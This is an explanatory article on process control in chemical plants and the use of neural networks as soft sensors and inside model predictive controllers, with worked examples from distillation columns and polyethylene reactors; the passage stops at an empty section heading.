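# Neural networks in the control loops of chemical plants, refineries and steel mills: what industry learned

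## How is a process plant controlled?

Process control keeps the flows, temperatures, pressures, levels and compositions in an industrial plant close to chosen values while the raw materials, weather and equipment change. It developed from about 1920 with the first large continuous plants, such as refineries and ammonia works. According to *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023), these plants began with one operator for each valve. That soon became impractical, and automatic controllers took over. Since about 1990, some plants have also done parts of this work with neural networks, which are mathematical functions that a computer fits to data. How much good or harm a network can do depends largely on where it is placed among the older equipment.

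### One distillation column

A column that separates methanol from water is a tall vessel with a stack of trays inside. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, and the vapour rises through the trays while liquid runs down over them. Methanol boils at a lower temperature than water, so it collects at the top. A condenser turns the top vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes water out of the rising vapour. Purer methanol takes more reflux and therefore more steam. Skogestad's lecture slides, *Plantwide process control*, give two purity limits for such a column: at most 1% water in the methanol and at most 5% methanol in the water.

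The upstream unit sets the feed rate. *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) lists five other flows that can be adjusted: the reflux, the vapour boiling up from the bottom (which depends on the steam), the vapour condensing at the top (which depends on the cooling) and the two products. Control engineers call these the manipulated variables. The controlled variables are the quantities they want to hold at a target value, called the setpoint: the liquid levels at the two ends, the pressure, a temperature partway up the column and, ultimately, the purities of the two products.

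Even when the two levels and the pressure are held steady, Skogestad calls the column "practically unstable", because the zone where methanol gives way to water drifts up or down until water breaks through at the top or methanol at the bottom. A thermometer inside the column is a simple way to track that zone, since liquid with more water in it boils at a higher temperature. Most columns therefore also need a fast temperature controller.

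### The feedback loop

Suppose the setpoint for one tray is 80 °C and the thermometer there reads 78 °C. The controller computes the error, 2 °C, and opens the steam valve a little. More vapour rises, the tray warms, and the controller repeats the calculation with a new reading. This cycle, from measurement to valve and back through the process, is called a feedback loop.

How far the valve should open depends on the process gain, which is the final change in the controlled variable per unit change in the manipulated variable. If an extra 0.1 tonnes of steam per hour eventually warms the tray by 0.8 °C, the gain is 8 °C per tonne per hour, and closing a gap of 2 °C takes another 0.25 tonnes per hour. If the true gain were 16, the same move would warm the tray by 4 °C and overshoot to 82 °C. The sign of the gain matters even more than its size. The gain is positive for steam, which warms the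 tray, and negative for reflux, which cools it. A controller with the wrong sign for steam would cut the steam when the tray was cold, making the tray colder, and then cut the steam again.

The standard device for a single loop is the PID controller. Żak (2009), in *Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) Control*, cites an estimate that more than 90% of control loops use one. It adds up three terms:

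$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

Here *u* is the adjustment to the steam, *e* is the error, and *K*, *T<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>d</sub>* are three numbers that an engineer tunes. The first term is proportional to the present error, and on its own it leaves some error uncorrected. Say a colder feed would cool the tray by 4 °C if nothing reacted, and the controller adds 0.125 tonnes per hour of steam for each degree of error. The tray then settles 2 °C low with 0.25 tonnes per hour of extra steam, because a smaller error would reduce that amount. Proportional controllers of the 1920s had this fault, and Skogestad describes how people had to correct the offset by hand. The second term, the integral, corrects it automatically by growing for as long as any error remains, here until the extra steam reaches the full 0.5 tonnes per hour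 needed. The third term reacts to how fast the error is changing. The first general-purpose controller with all three terms went on sale in 1939.

The formula contains nothing specific to distillation, which is a large part of its appeal. A plant can have hundreds of such loops, and engineers don't have to model the process for each one.

### The layers above the loops

In a modern plant the basic loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the main control computers, which also run the alarms and the operators' screens. The temperature loop can hold the column at 80 °C, but the customer is paying for purity, and the temperature needed for a given purity changes with the feed, so the setpoint has to change too. Composition analysers, typically gas chromatographs, are too slow for the basic loops. More reflux also has nearly the opposite effect on composition to more steam, so separate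 purity controllers at the two ends of the column can work against each other.

Model predictive control (MPC) controls both ends of the column at once. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the method. At each interval, a computer uses an explicit model of how the plant responds to predict its future behaviour. It searches for the sequence of adjustments that gives the best predicted result within the limits, makes only the first adjustment, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. On the column, MPC usually leaves the valves to the basic loops, and its manipulated variables are the setpoints for the tray temperature and the reflux. Engineers call this layer advanced process control (APC). MPC is its best-known form, though Skogestad finds that most plants outside refining and petrochemicals still rely on combinations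 of simpler elements.

Above that there may be an economic optimiser, a program that looks for the steady operating point at which the cost of feed and energy, less the value of the products, is lowest. The optimum always has the more valuable product at its purity limit, because each kilogram of water left in the methanol sells at the price of methanol. In practice the plant must aim above the limit to allow for measurement error and imperfect control. Skogestad's slides give the example of a product that must be at least 95% pure and goes straight to the customer. The measurement may be off by 1 percentage point and imperfect control adds swings of 2 points, so the safe setpoint is 98%. Tighter control that halved the swings would allow a setpoint of 97%, and the plant would give away less purity. If the product went into a large mixing tank first, the swings would average out and 96% would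 be enough. Much of the money in advanced control comes from reducing this margin, and a neural network can help by improving either the measurement or the control.

The layers can work independently because they run at different speeds. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should be four to ten times slower than the one below. A typical loop covers about 63% of the distance to a new setpoint in one "time constant" and 98% in four, so the lower layer has nearly reached its setpoint by the time the upper layer changes it again.

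Many plants lack the top of this structure, so a process engineer or an operator picks the setpoints. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* describe automatic economic optimisation as rare and manual control as still common.

### The safety side

Plants install process control mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems* by HSE, the UK's safety regulator. HSE asks that the systems protecting against accidents be sufficiently independent of the controls.

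Suppose the cooling water to the condenser stops. The vapour no longer condenses, and the pressure climbs from its normal 1 bar (the pressures here are invented too). The pressure loop opens the cooling valve fully, but there is no water to flow through it. At 1.5 bar an alarm sounds, and the operator should cut the steam. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. If the steam is still on and the pressure reaches 1.8 bar, the safety instrumented system shuts it off and brings the column to a safe state, using its own pressure sensor, logic and valve. If that valve sticks, a relief valve, which is mechanical and needs no computer, opens at 2.2 bar and lets vapour out to limit the pressure.

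An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit. On this column, an interlock might keep the steam valve closed until cooling water is flowing. A blocking interlock releases by itself once conditions are right, but after a shutdown a person should normally have to reset the system. Some interlocks run in the DCS, but those that guard against serious accidents belong in the safety instrumented system, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers lists as a separate layer from basic process control. The hardware must be separate too, because if the pressure loop and the shutdown shared a sensor, one stuck sensor would disable both.

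| Layer | When it acts | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loops (PID) | About every second | The operator, by switching a loop to manual |
| MPC | About every minute | The operator, by switching it off and setting the loops by hand |
| Economic optimiser | Hourly for one unit, daily for the whole plant | Operators and process engineers, by entering other targets |
| Alarms | When a reading leaves its normal range | Operators, who may suppress some alarms under site rules |
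| Interlocks and safety instrumented system | Within seconds of a limit | Only people with authorisation, and on the record |
| Relief valve | When pressure lifts it | Nobody in the control room; someone has to isolate it physically |

The paces of the first three layers come from Qin and Badgwell. The last column describes good practice, which sites don't always follow. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes an accident in which the pressure controller was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed and the relief valves were out of action.

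### What a neural network adds

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the column's temperatures, pressure and flows, into one or more output numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function. The curves let the network fit relationships that aren't straight lines. To fit a network to a plant, engineers might collect two thousand laboratory measurements of methanol purity and match each with the sensor readings from the same moment. A computer compares the network's outputs with the laboratory values, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the data again, often many times. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual precaution of leaving some of the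 data out of the fitting and using it to test the network.

Such a test depends on the quality of the records. Himmel and colleagues warn that old data may no longer represent the plant because equipment fouls and ages and engineers modify it, a gradual change called drift. Fresh experiments take time on slow processes and can mean stopping production. Skogestad goes further in his slides and dismisses machine learning as unrealistic for process control. He argues that it needs a lot of data and that the data exist only once the plant has been running. The second objection is hard to answer for a new plant. The strength of the first depends on which of four quite different jobs the network does.

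The mildest use is as a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity the plant cannot measure quickly. On the column, a network could estimate the water in the methanol every minute from temperatures and flows while the analyser is still processing its last sample. Soft sensors predate neural networks, and Skogestad counts simple ones among the standard tools of the 1960s. If the network puts the water at 0.8% when it is really 1.3%, the controller above cuts steam and the plant makes methanol it cannot sell, until an analyser or laboratory result reveals the error. Overestimating the water wastes steam. The temperature and pressure loops still run on real measurements, so the damage is usually limited to product and profit.

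A network can also correct a physical model. Engineers know the balances of mass and energy well, but they know other things poorly, such as how efficiently each tray in a column separates. In a hybrid model, the equations supply the balances and the network estimates what engineers know poorly. Himmel and colleagues say hybrids predict better outside the range of the data than purely fitted models do. A wrong correction shifts whatever the plant computes from the model, such as an optimiser's setpoints, so the column may run steadily at the wrong operating point. How far wrong the prediction can go depends on where the correction enters the model. The prediction still has to conserve mass if the network supplies a term inside the balances, but not if the network adds a number to the model's final answer.

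Errors in the network matter more when it is the model inside MPC, where it predicts how temperature and purity will respond to each set of moves the computer tries out. If the network puts the gain at half its true value, the controller makes moves twice as large as they should be, and the column may start to oscillate. If the network gets the sign of the gain wrong, the controller pushes the plant away from its target and does so again after each new measurement. The search adds to the risk because it picks the moves with the best predicted result, and some of those look good only because the prediction is wrong. Limits give partial protection. The controller can enforce a cap on steam flow whatever the network predicts, but its ability to keep impurity below a cap depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

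In the fourth position, the network is the decision rule, taking in measurements and outputting a valve position or setpoint. It may be trained to imitate an existing controller, which is useful when MPC takes too long to compute, or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A wrong output leads to a wrong control action on the plant. The network makes no explicit prediction that an engineer can compare with what happened next, and unless someone has built limits around it, the next safeguards are the alarms and the safety system.

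A plant can use a network in any of these positions in advisory mode, where the system recommends a change and a person decides whether to enter it, or in closed loop, where the output goes to the plant automatically. In advisory mode, a bad recommendation does harm only if an operator accepts it. In guidance written when parts of the international safety standard IEC 61508 were still drafts, HSE treats expert systems as normally a support tool for operators. HSE says that a learning system in direct control of a process "should be considered novel" and that the operating company should provide an adequate assessment of the risks.

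## What were neural networks first used for in plants?

Early designs for neural networks in plants addressed a measurement problem. A plant measures its temperatures and flows every few seconds, but the property the customer pays for often has to be measured in a laboratory, and the result arrives hours later. Skeirik, in *Neural network process measurement and control*, gives the example of carpet fibre. Carpet makers care how evenly the fibre takes up dye, which is slow and expensive to test.

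In 1990, inventors at two American companies applied for patents on ways to fill this gap with a neural network. Both designs put the network above the PID loops, where it helps choose their setpoints. A patent describes a design and what its inventors hope it will do, but it isn't evidence that any plant ran the system or that it worked well.

### The patents of 1990

Grayson and Rudd, in *Process control using neural network*, wrote that nobody had yet reported a commercial application of neural networks. They had found only two earlier articles on their use in control, both theoretical. Patent applicants have a reason to understate earlier work, but the timing is consistent with the other sources.

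One example is a bleaching line in a paper mill. Raw pulp gets most of its colour from lignin, which the mill removes with chlorine compounds, caustic soda and oxygen. The laboratory measures the remaining lignin in samples taken after two stages of treatment. The bleaching reaction takes 90 to 120 minutes, while the chemical doses can change within two minutes, so corrections based on laboratory results come too late for the pulp that was sampled. An optical sensor measures the pulp's brightness about two minutes into the reaction. The network combines that reading with temperature, flow, chemical concentration and other measurements to predict the final result. If the prediction is off target, the system changes the setpoints of the PID loops that add the chemicals.

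Ordinary rules average and filter the readings before the network runs, then check its output against limits and decide which setpoints to move. Grayson and Rudd built the system from two off-the-shelf PC programs, a database and a neural-network package called NeuroShell. They admit that a network is "not guaranteed to always be correct" and propose to judge it by how often its answers match an expert's. When a prediction differs from the measured value by more than about 2%, the program collects new examples for retraining. It first rejects any with impossible readings, such as those from a broken sensor wire.

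Skeirik's patent belonged first to the chemical company DuPont. It passed to Pavilion Technologies, a vendor whose neural controllers later ran polymer reactors, and then to Rockwell Automation. The patent covers in much more detail when a plant should ignore the network. Engineers set a high and a low limit for each input, because a reading outside that range probably means the sensor has failed. When a reading is out of range, the system either holds the value at the limit or stops using the network for control.

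The design also compares each laboratory result with the network's prediction. Laboratory results scatter too, so a single miss proves little, but the software can test whether the errors over several samples differ from zero by more than chance would explain. If they do, it sets a flag that makes the controller ignore the network, and the plant keeps running without it. If the network's output points to a safety or operating problem, the software advises the operator to shut the process down. That advice depends on the network it is supposed to guard against, so it falls well short of the independent protection HSE asks for. The hardware offers more separation, since Skeirik keeps the basic loops in the DCS and allows the supervisory software to run on another computer. The loops can then keep working if that computer stops.

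Two companion patents with many of the same drawings are more ambitious. *Computer neural network supervisory process control system and method* aims to replace the human operator with a network that learns from operators' past setpoint changes. The training data must include plenty of intervals in which operators changed nothing, so that the network also learns when not to act. *Neural network/expert system process control system and method* pairs the network with an expert system, a program of if-then rules. The network supplies continuously varying quantities that are poorly understood, while the rules make yes-or-no decisions that engineers understand. The rules can also modify how the network's output affects the plant. This patent also allows a network to move valves and other actuators directly.

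### From laboratory sample to minute-by-minute estimate

The methanol column shows how a soft sensor works in practice (the numbers are invented). The laboratory tests the methanol for water every four hours and takes 90 minutes to report each result. In a year it produces about 2,200 results, while the column's instruments record more than half a million minutes of temperatures and flows. The network can learn only from moments that have both a laboratory result and instrument readings.

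The result that arrives at 09:30 describes methanol that left the column at 08:00, so it must be paired with the 08:00 readings. Pairing it with the 09:30 readings would train the network to link purity with conditions that came later. Skeirik's method avoids this by storing every reading and sample with its time. If material takes hours to travel from one unit to the next, some inputs have to come from even earlier.

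Once the network is in service, each new laboratory result corrects its minute-by-minute estimate. The simplest method adds an offset, *b*, to the network's output:

$$\hat{y}(t) = f(x(t)) + b, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(y_{\text{lab}} - \hat{y}(t_s)\big)$$

Here *x(t)* stands for the readings at time *t*, *f* is the network and *ŷ* is the estimate reported to the plant. The laboratory value *y*<sub>lab</sub> is for a sample taken at time *t<sub>s</sub>*, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of the error corrected at once. Suppose the estimate at 08:00 was 0.8% water, and at 09:30 the laboratory reports 1.0% for a sample taken at 08:00. If α is 0.5 and the offset *b* was zero, *b* becomes 0.1. If the network's own output at 09:30 is 0.7%, the soft sensor now reports 0.8%. Correcting the whole error at once would be faster, but random variation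 in the laboratory results would then make the estimate jump about.

Skeirik retrains the network instead. One version keeps a fixed number of recent samples, and each new sample replaces the oldest. Retraining can change how the estimate depends on each reading, whereas an offset shifts every estimate by the same amount. But retraining also gives a bad sample more influence. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, warn that a model that updates itself gets worse if it learns from an abnormal sample. The reference measurement can be faulty, for instance when a blocked sampling line keeps an analyser from getting enough material, but plants usually assume in such cases that the estimate is wrong.

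### What changes when a controller acts on the estimate

An operator who sees a neural network's estimate of product quality on a screen can compare it with other readings and wait for the next sample, whereas a controller acts on it every minute without those checks. Frequent adjustments can be very useful in a plant that otherwise measures product quality only once a day.

Kano and Ogawa describe a soft sensor for a petrol column at Showa Denko's ethylene plant in Oita, Japan. The column runs under MPC, and one of the controller's limits is the concentration of aromatics (benzene and related compounds), which the laboratory usually measures once a day. The soft sensor estimated this concentration from eight measurements from the column and the outlet temperature of the upstream furnace four hours earlier, the time material takes to reach the column. Neither of its two versions was a neural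 network. The first was a linear model that the engineers updated with each daily result. Over 300 days its typical error (root mean square) was 1.33 percentage points, and its estimates were consistently off after the compressor pressure changed around day 100. The other version built a small new model for each estimate from similar past periods, and its error was 0.90 points. Kano and Ogawa don't report how much closer to the limit the column could then run.

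A controller can hide the soft sensor's error. Suppose MPC on the methanol column holds the estimated water content at its target of 0.9%, just inside the 1% limit. Shortly after the 08:00 sample, a thermometer starts to misread, making the estimate 0.3 percentage points too low. The controller cuts steam until the estimate is back at 0.9%. The true water content is now 1.2%, but the operator's screen shows 0.9%.

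The first evidence comes at 13:30, when the result of the noon sample arrives. Because α is 0.5, the offset removes only half of the error, and the controller settles at a true value of 1.05%. The correction after the 17:30 result brings the methanol back within the limit. Unless an operator steps in after the first bad result, the column will have made unsaleable methanol for most of nine hours. Kano and Ogawa therefore warn against blindly trusting estimates in a control system, and recommend checking continuously whether the soft sensor is still valid.

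Researchers at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne were also working on moving from estimation to control. In *On the Application of Artificial Neural Networks to Process Control* (1995), Willis, Montague and Peel used neural networks to estimate quality variables from industrial data and showed the advantage of using these estimates for feedback. They then considered using a network as the model inside the controller, with an optimiser choosing the settings of standard industrial controllers.

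### How common were they?

Soft sensors became common, but mostly without neural networks. Kano and Ogawa present a 2009 survey in which engineers at Japanese chemical and refining companies reported 439 soft sensors in use, three of which were neural networks.

| Process | Linear models | Neural networks | Physical, hybrid and other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 303 | 0 | 28 | 331 |
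| Reaction | 75 | 0 | 11 | 86 |
| Polymerisation | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the linear models used multiple regression, which estimates quality as a weighted sum of the readings. Another 93 used partial least squares, which first combines readings that rise and fall together, such as the temperatures of neighbouring trays, into a few composite variables and copes better when the inputs overlap. Kano and Ogawa explain the preference for linear models by the way plants operate. A column making one product stays within a narrow range, where a straight line is usually close enough to the true curve. A network's ability to fit curves then adds little, and the network still needs data and upkeep.

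The survey covers only the member companies of one committee in one country, and its 2009 count doesn't show how many networks plants had already tried and dropped. The count is still consistent with a wider gap between research and practice. Neural networks appear about four times as often as partial least squares in the publications that *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) reviews. Researchers had tested most of the soft sensors on industrial data, but industry had used only some of the methods, including ordinary neural networks. The review notes that companies may not publish everything they run, so real use could be higher than the literature suggests.

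Kano and Ogawa's respondents complained most often that models lose accuracy as the plant changes, which happens with both linear and neural models. Kano and Fujiwara's *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (2013) reports a similar complaint from a later questionnaire, in which respondents also cited differences between individual pieces of equipment as a problem.

The best early count of neural networks inside controllers comes from Qin and Badgwell, who began collecting figures from MPC vendors in mid-1999. The vendors reported 4,542 applications of linear MPC and 93 of nonlinear MPC, in which the effect of a control move can depend on where the plant is operating. Pavilion had 43 of the 93 and AspenTech had 6, and both companies combined a neural network with a linear model. The other 44 used physical equations or polynomials. Neural networks were therefore used in about 1%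 of all the applications.

That percentage is rough. Each vendor decided what to call an application, so a controller for an entire chemical plant could count the same as an engine controller used in thousands of vehicles. The count leaves out work that operating companies did themselves, whether with licensed software, as at ExxonMobil and DuPont, or with their own, as at Eastman Chemical. DuPont's absence matters because Skeirik's patent began there. The survey also omits some vendors and doesn't cover soft sensors. Even so, these omissions could not easily reverse the gap between 49 and 4,542.

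In 2001, Lennox, Montague and colleagues published *Industrial application of neural networks*, a report on a two-year programme involving Newcastle University, the computer-services company EDS and 24 international companies based in the UK. The work included fault detection in a vitrification process, which turns material into glass, and predictive control of a petrol engine. They concluded that networks can improve monitoring and control, but that the gain depends on the problem and "in many applications the use of neural networks may not be justified". Their report is stronger evidence than a vendor's list of successes because the programme also recorded the practical difficulties.

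The Japanese survey suggests that little had changed by 2009. Fifteen of the 19 respondents didn't use neural-network control, and the other four used it only sometimes. The companies did use other advanced control, reporting 305 MPC applications, up from 197 in 1995. Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant had 54 linear MPC applications, 2 nonlinear ones and 5,006 PID loops. Kano and Ogawa attribute the neglect of neural and other less common methods to a lack of practical, easy-to-use tools and the difficulty of developing them in-house.

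Polymer plants were the main exception. The vendors Qin and Badgwell surveyed listed 21 nonlinear applications in these plants and only 17 linear ones, though they gave no sector for another 1,601 linear applications. Pavilion supplied 15 of the 21. A polymer reactor often switches between grades of plastic that need different conditions, so a linear model that fits one grade may be badly wrong for the next. But Kano and Ogawa found the expense of nonlinear control hard to justify in Japan, because most polymer plants already met their quality targets with existing controls and some manual adjustment by operators.

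## How did neural networks control polymer reactors?

A polyethylene reactor joins ethylene molecules into long chains, and the length of the chains largely determines what the plastic is good for. Plants track chain length through the melt index, the number of grams of molten plastic that flow through a standard opening in ten minutes. Plastic with short chains flows easily, so it has a high melt index and suits injection moulding. Film needs longer chains and a lower melt index. Hydrogen ends growing chains early, so adding it usually raises the melt index. Adding butene puts short branches on the chains, so they pack less tightly and the plastic is less dense.

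One reactor makes many such products, called grades. In *Control of a Linear Polyethylene Reactor and Evaluation of Economic Benefits*, Da Silva, Fontes and Embiruçu (2026) designed a controller for a Braskem plant in Brazil and simulated grades with melt indices from 0.7 to 55. The reactor keeps running while operators change grades. Until the new conditions settle, it makes off-specification plastic that sells for less, so faster changes are worth money. Pavilion sold a neural controller called Process Perfecter for this kind of work.

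### Why one linear model was not enough

Suppose one extra unit of hydrogen raises the melt index by 15% in every grade (an invented figure). It adds 0.15 in a grade with a melt index of 1 and 3 in a grade with a melt index of 20, so the process gain is twenty times larger in the second grade. A linear model has only one gain, so a controller using a model fitted to the first grade would make moves twenty times too large in the second.

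In this case, if the controller works with the logarithm of the melt index, the gain is the same in every grade. Qin and Badgwell note that most linear MPC products let engineers transform variables this way, and that engineers often do so with distillation compositions. But the method requires the curve to have a known, simple shape. Other relationships in a polymer reactor are more complicated. In one family of grades at the Braskem plant, more ethylene in the solution raises the fraction of ethylene that turns into plastic, while in another family it lowers that fraction.

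Piche, Keeler and colleagues describe the method Pavilion used in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*. Their main example is a Chevron Chemical reactor in Texas that changed grade every few days. Several of its gains varied by a factor of ten or more.

A nonlinear controller could use a physical model instead of a neural network. *Nonlinear product property control in industrial gas‐phase polyethylene reactors* describes a model-based controller that adjusts hydrogen and butene so that melt index and density follow planned paths from one grade to the next. But physical models are expensive to develop, and each one fits only one process. Fitting a nonlinear model to experiments is also expensive. According to Qin and Badgwell, the plant test for an ordinary linear controller changes each manipulated variable 8 to 15 times and can last 5 to 15 days, with engineers watching around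 the clock. Few plants would repeat such a test for every grade.

Plants had years of stored operating records, but MPC engineers mostly ignored them, partly because the existing controls had been running at the time and had masked how the process responds to a change. Piche and colleagues still used the records to determine where the process eventually settles under many different conditions. They took the speed of the response from a plant test in a single operating region.

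### What the controller calculates

Piche and colleagues give a simple version of the cost that the controller minimises at each interval:

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[(y_{t+i}-r_{t+i})^2+(u_{t+i}-u_{t+i-1})^2\Big]$$

Here *y* is the predicted value of a controlled variable such as the melt index, *r* is its setpoint, *u* is a manipulated variable such as the hydrogen setpoint, and *T* is the number of intervals the controller looks ahead. The first term grows with the distance from the target, and the second grows with the size of each move in *u*, which discourages abrupt changes. The commercial software had thirteen terms, and Qin and Badgwell's description of it includes no direct penalty on moves. In their description, errors late in the prediction get more weight than early ones, which favors gradual corrections.

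The search must also respect two sets of limits:

$$u_{\min}\le u_{t+i}\le u_{\max},\qquad \Delta u_{\min}\le u_{t+i}-u_{t+i-1}\le \Delta u_{\max}$$

The first set limits the input itself, and the second limits how much it can change in one interval. If hydrogen has to fall from 8 units to 4 and the rate limit is 0.2 units per interval, the change takes at least 20 intervals, whatever the model predicts.

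Process Perfecter instead treats limits on controlled variables as soft, meaning that it can plan moves that cross them, but with a penalty. A large disturbance can push the melt index out of range for a while no matter what the controller does, and if the calculation prohibited this, it would have no solution. The Braskem design uses both soft and hard limits. It penalizes conversion, the fraction of ethylene that becomes plastic, outside the range of 93% to 96%, and the controller must not plan for conversion to fall below 92%.

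### Combining the network with a linear model

The neural network predicts where each controlled variable will settle if the inputs stay constant:

$$y_{ss}=NN(u)$$

Engineers train the neural network on the plant's records and can specify which inputs affect which outputs. The slope of an output with respect to an input is the network's estimate of the process gain at that point. If the network predicts a melt index of 12.0 at 8.0 units of hydrogen and 12.4 at 8.1 units, the estimated gain is 4.

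A separate linear model describes how the process gets from one settled state to another:

$$y_t=-a_1y_{t-1}-a_2y_{t-2}+b_1u_{t-d-1}+b_2u_{t-d-2}$$

In this equation *y* and *u* are departures from the starting state. Each new output depends on the two previous outputs and two earlier inputs, and *d* is the number of intervals before an input has any effect. The model's own steady-state gain is (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 + *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>). Pavilion's patent *Method and apparatus for dynamic and steady state modeling* (Martin, Boe and colleagues, 1999) explains that the *a* terms describe the natural response of the process and don't affect the part of the gain that comes from the input. Engineers can therefore correct the gain without changing the timing by multiplying both *b* terms by the same number.

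The patent illustrates this with an input that rises from 100 to 110. The network predicts that the output will settle at 5, up from 4, so the gain is 0.10. A linear model fitted under other conditions might predict 5.5, which implies a gain of 0.15. Multiplying the linear model's *b* terms by two thirds makes it predict 5 as well.

This correction uses the gain at the reactor's current operating point, which can be a poor guide to a long transition. Suppose the melt index has to fall from 12 to 2, which requires cutting hydrogen from 8 units to 4 (again, all the numbers are invented). The gain is 4 at the start and 1 at the end. A controller that used a gain of 4 throughout would plan to cut hydrogen by only 2.5 units, and the melt index would settle at about 4.3. Going from 2 back to 12 is more awkward, because the controller would start with a gain of 1 and plan to add 10 units of hydrogen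 when 4 are enough. New measurements would correct the plan along the way, but in a slow process the melt index could overshoot before the corrections took effect.

Pavilion's controller therefore uses the gain at both ends. When the setpoint changes, an optimiser first uses the network to find the inputs at which the reactor should settle for the new grade. The controller takes the gain *g<sub>i</sub>* at the initial input *u<sub>i</sub>* and the gain *g<sub>f</sub>* at the final input *u<sub>f</sub>*, and draws a straight line between them:

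$$g(u)=g_i+(g_f-g_i)\,\frac{u-u_i}{u_f-u_i}$$

Halfway through the change, with hydrogen at 6 units, the gain is 4 + (1 − 4) × 0.5 = 2.5. The gain also averages 2.5 over the whole change, so the 4-unit cut in hydrogen lowers the melt index by 2.5 × 4 = 10, as required.

Putting this line into the linear model adds terms in the square of the input:

$$\delta y_t=-a_1\delta y_{t-1}-a_2\delta y_{t-2}+\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(v_j\,\delta u_{t-d-j}+w_j\,\delta u_{t-d-j}^2\big)$$

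$$v_j=\frac{b_j(1+a_1+a_2)}{b_1+b_2}\,g_i,\qquad w_j=\frac{b_j(1+a_1+a_2)}{b_1+b_2}\cdot\frac{g_f-g_i}{u_f-u_i}$$

The δ marks a departure from the starting state. The *v* terms set the model's starting gain, and the *w* terms change it along the way. Taken literally, the published formula multiplies the whole departure from the start by the interpolated gain, so in the example it predicts a final drop of 4 × 1 = 4 in the melt index instead of 10. Halving the *w* terms would remove the discrepancy. The discrepancy probably matters less than it seems to, because the controller recalculates the starting gain at each interval and the two versions converge as the reactor nears the new grade.

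For speed and accuracy, the method interpolates the gain along a straight line between the two ends of a transition instead of computing it from the network at every point. The optimiser tries many sequences of moves and would otherwise have to run the network at every step of each sequence. Martin and colleagues also point out that the network is reliable near conditions in which the plant has settled, but much less so in between. Their method assumes that both ends of a transition are near such conditions, which is reasonable for a grade the plant has made before but doubtful for a new one.

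The method also assumes that only the size of the response changes from grade to grade. Qin and Badgwell note that it cannot represent a process that responds quickly in one operating region and slowly in another.

### Letting engineers limit the nonlinearity

Engineers could set a lower and an upper bound on the two gains. If a plant's old linear controller used a gain of 2, its engineers might begin with bounds of 1.9 and 2.1. The network's gains of 4 and 1 would become 2.1 and 1.9, and the new controller would behave almost like the old one. Wider bounds of 1.5 and 3 would give gains of 3 and 1.5, and bounds of 0.5 and 5 would leave the network's values unchanged.

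Piche and colleagues say this option was important for acceptance of the model in many applications. It let engineers who knew linear MPC move to the new method gradually. It also helped with extrapolation. The slope of a typical network tends towards zero outside the range of its training data, and a gain that is too small or has the wrong sign produces bad control moves. Pavilion had also begun to bound the gains during training. Later vendors built networks with limits on the slope everywhere. *An Essential Evolution in Nonlinear Polymer Production Control*, which promotes a rival controller for polyethylene, describes one such network.

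The patent also proposes taking no control action when the error is no larger than the model's usual inaccuracy, since reacting to random variation can make a process more variable. It proposes keeping a running total of the errors to detect small ones that persist.

The other precaution is a physical model that takes over gradually where the network has little training data:

$$Y(u)=\alpha(u)\,f(u)+\big(1-\alpha(u)\big)\,h(u)$$

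Here *f* is the network, *h* is the physical model and α is the confidence in the network, from 0 to 1. If the network predicts a melt index of 6, the physical model predicts 10 and α is 0.25, the combined prediction is 9. AspenTech's competing controller used a similar idea but fell back on its own linear model, so engineers didn't have to build a physical model.

### The Chevron reactor at Cedar Bayou

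Chevron Chemical's reactor at Cedar Bayou, Texas, made about 230,000 tons of high-density polyethylene a year. Its neural network controller had 7 inputs and 5 outputs. Piche and colleagues trained the network on two years of records covering every product the reactor made.

They derived the linear dynamic models from the records and from knowledge of the process, without step tests, in which engineers deliberately change an input and watch the response. This avoided disrupting the plant, but it departed from their standard method and relied on the kind of data that they say often cannot show how a process responds over time. They call the resulting models accurate but give no error figure.

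According to Piche and colleagues, the variance of the melt index halved, as did the average transition time, which had been several hours. Unscheduled shutdowns stopped. The controller had been running for two years, and operators accepted it well.

Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so halving the variance reduces it by about 29%. If the plant sets its safety margin in proportion to the standard deviation, the margin shrinks by the same percentage. The shorter transitions could easily be worth more. At 230,000 tons a year, the reactor makes about 26 tons an hour. If it changed grade every four days and each change took three hours instead of six, it would make roughly 7,000 fewer tons of off-grade plastic a year. The frequency and hours are invented, but they fit the published description.

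All six people who reported these results worked for Pavilion. The results came from a 1998 conference paper by Goff, Johnson and Gerules. Johnson and Gerules are two of the six, and Goff was at Pavilion by 2002, when *Advanced Control Strategies for Polyolefin Gas Phase Processes*, by Hwang, Johnson and Goff, described the company's methods for such reactors. Chevron may well have agreed with the figures, but the vendor published them.

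The results compare the same reactor before and after Pavilion's controller went into service, so they include the effects of any changes in the product mix, the catalyst or the operators' habits. A controlled trial, such as alternating between the old and new controllers over comparable grade changes, would have been stronger evidence. Piche and colleagues don't say how the reactor was controlled before, or how often it used to shut down unexpectedly. They report that linear and gain-scheduled controllers had limited success, but on similar reactors. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the whole project improved the plant than that a neural network was necessary.

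### Erdölchemie and other plants

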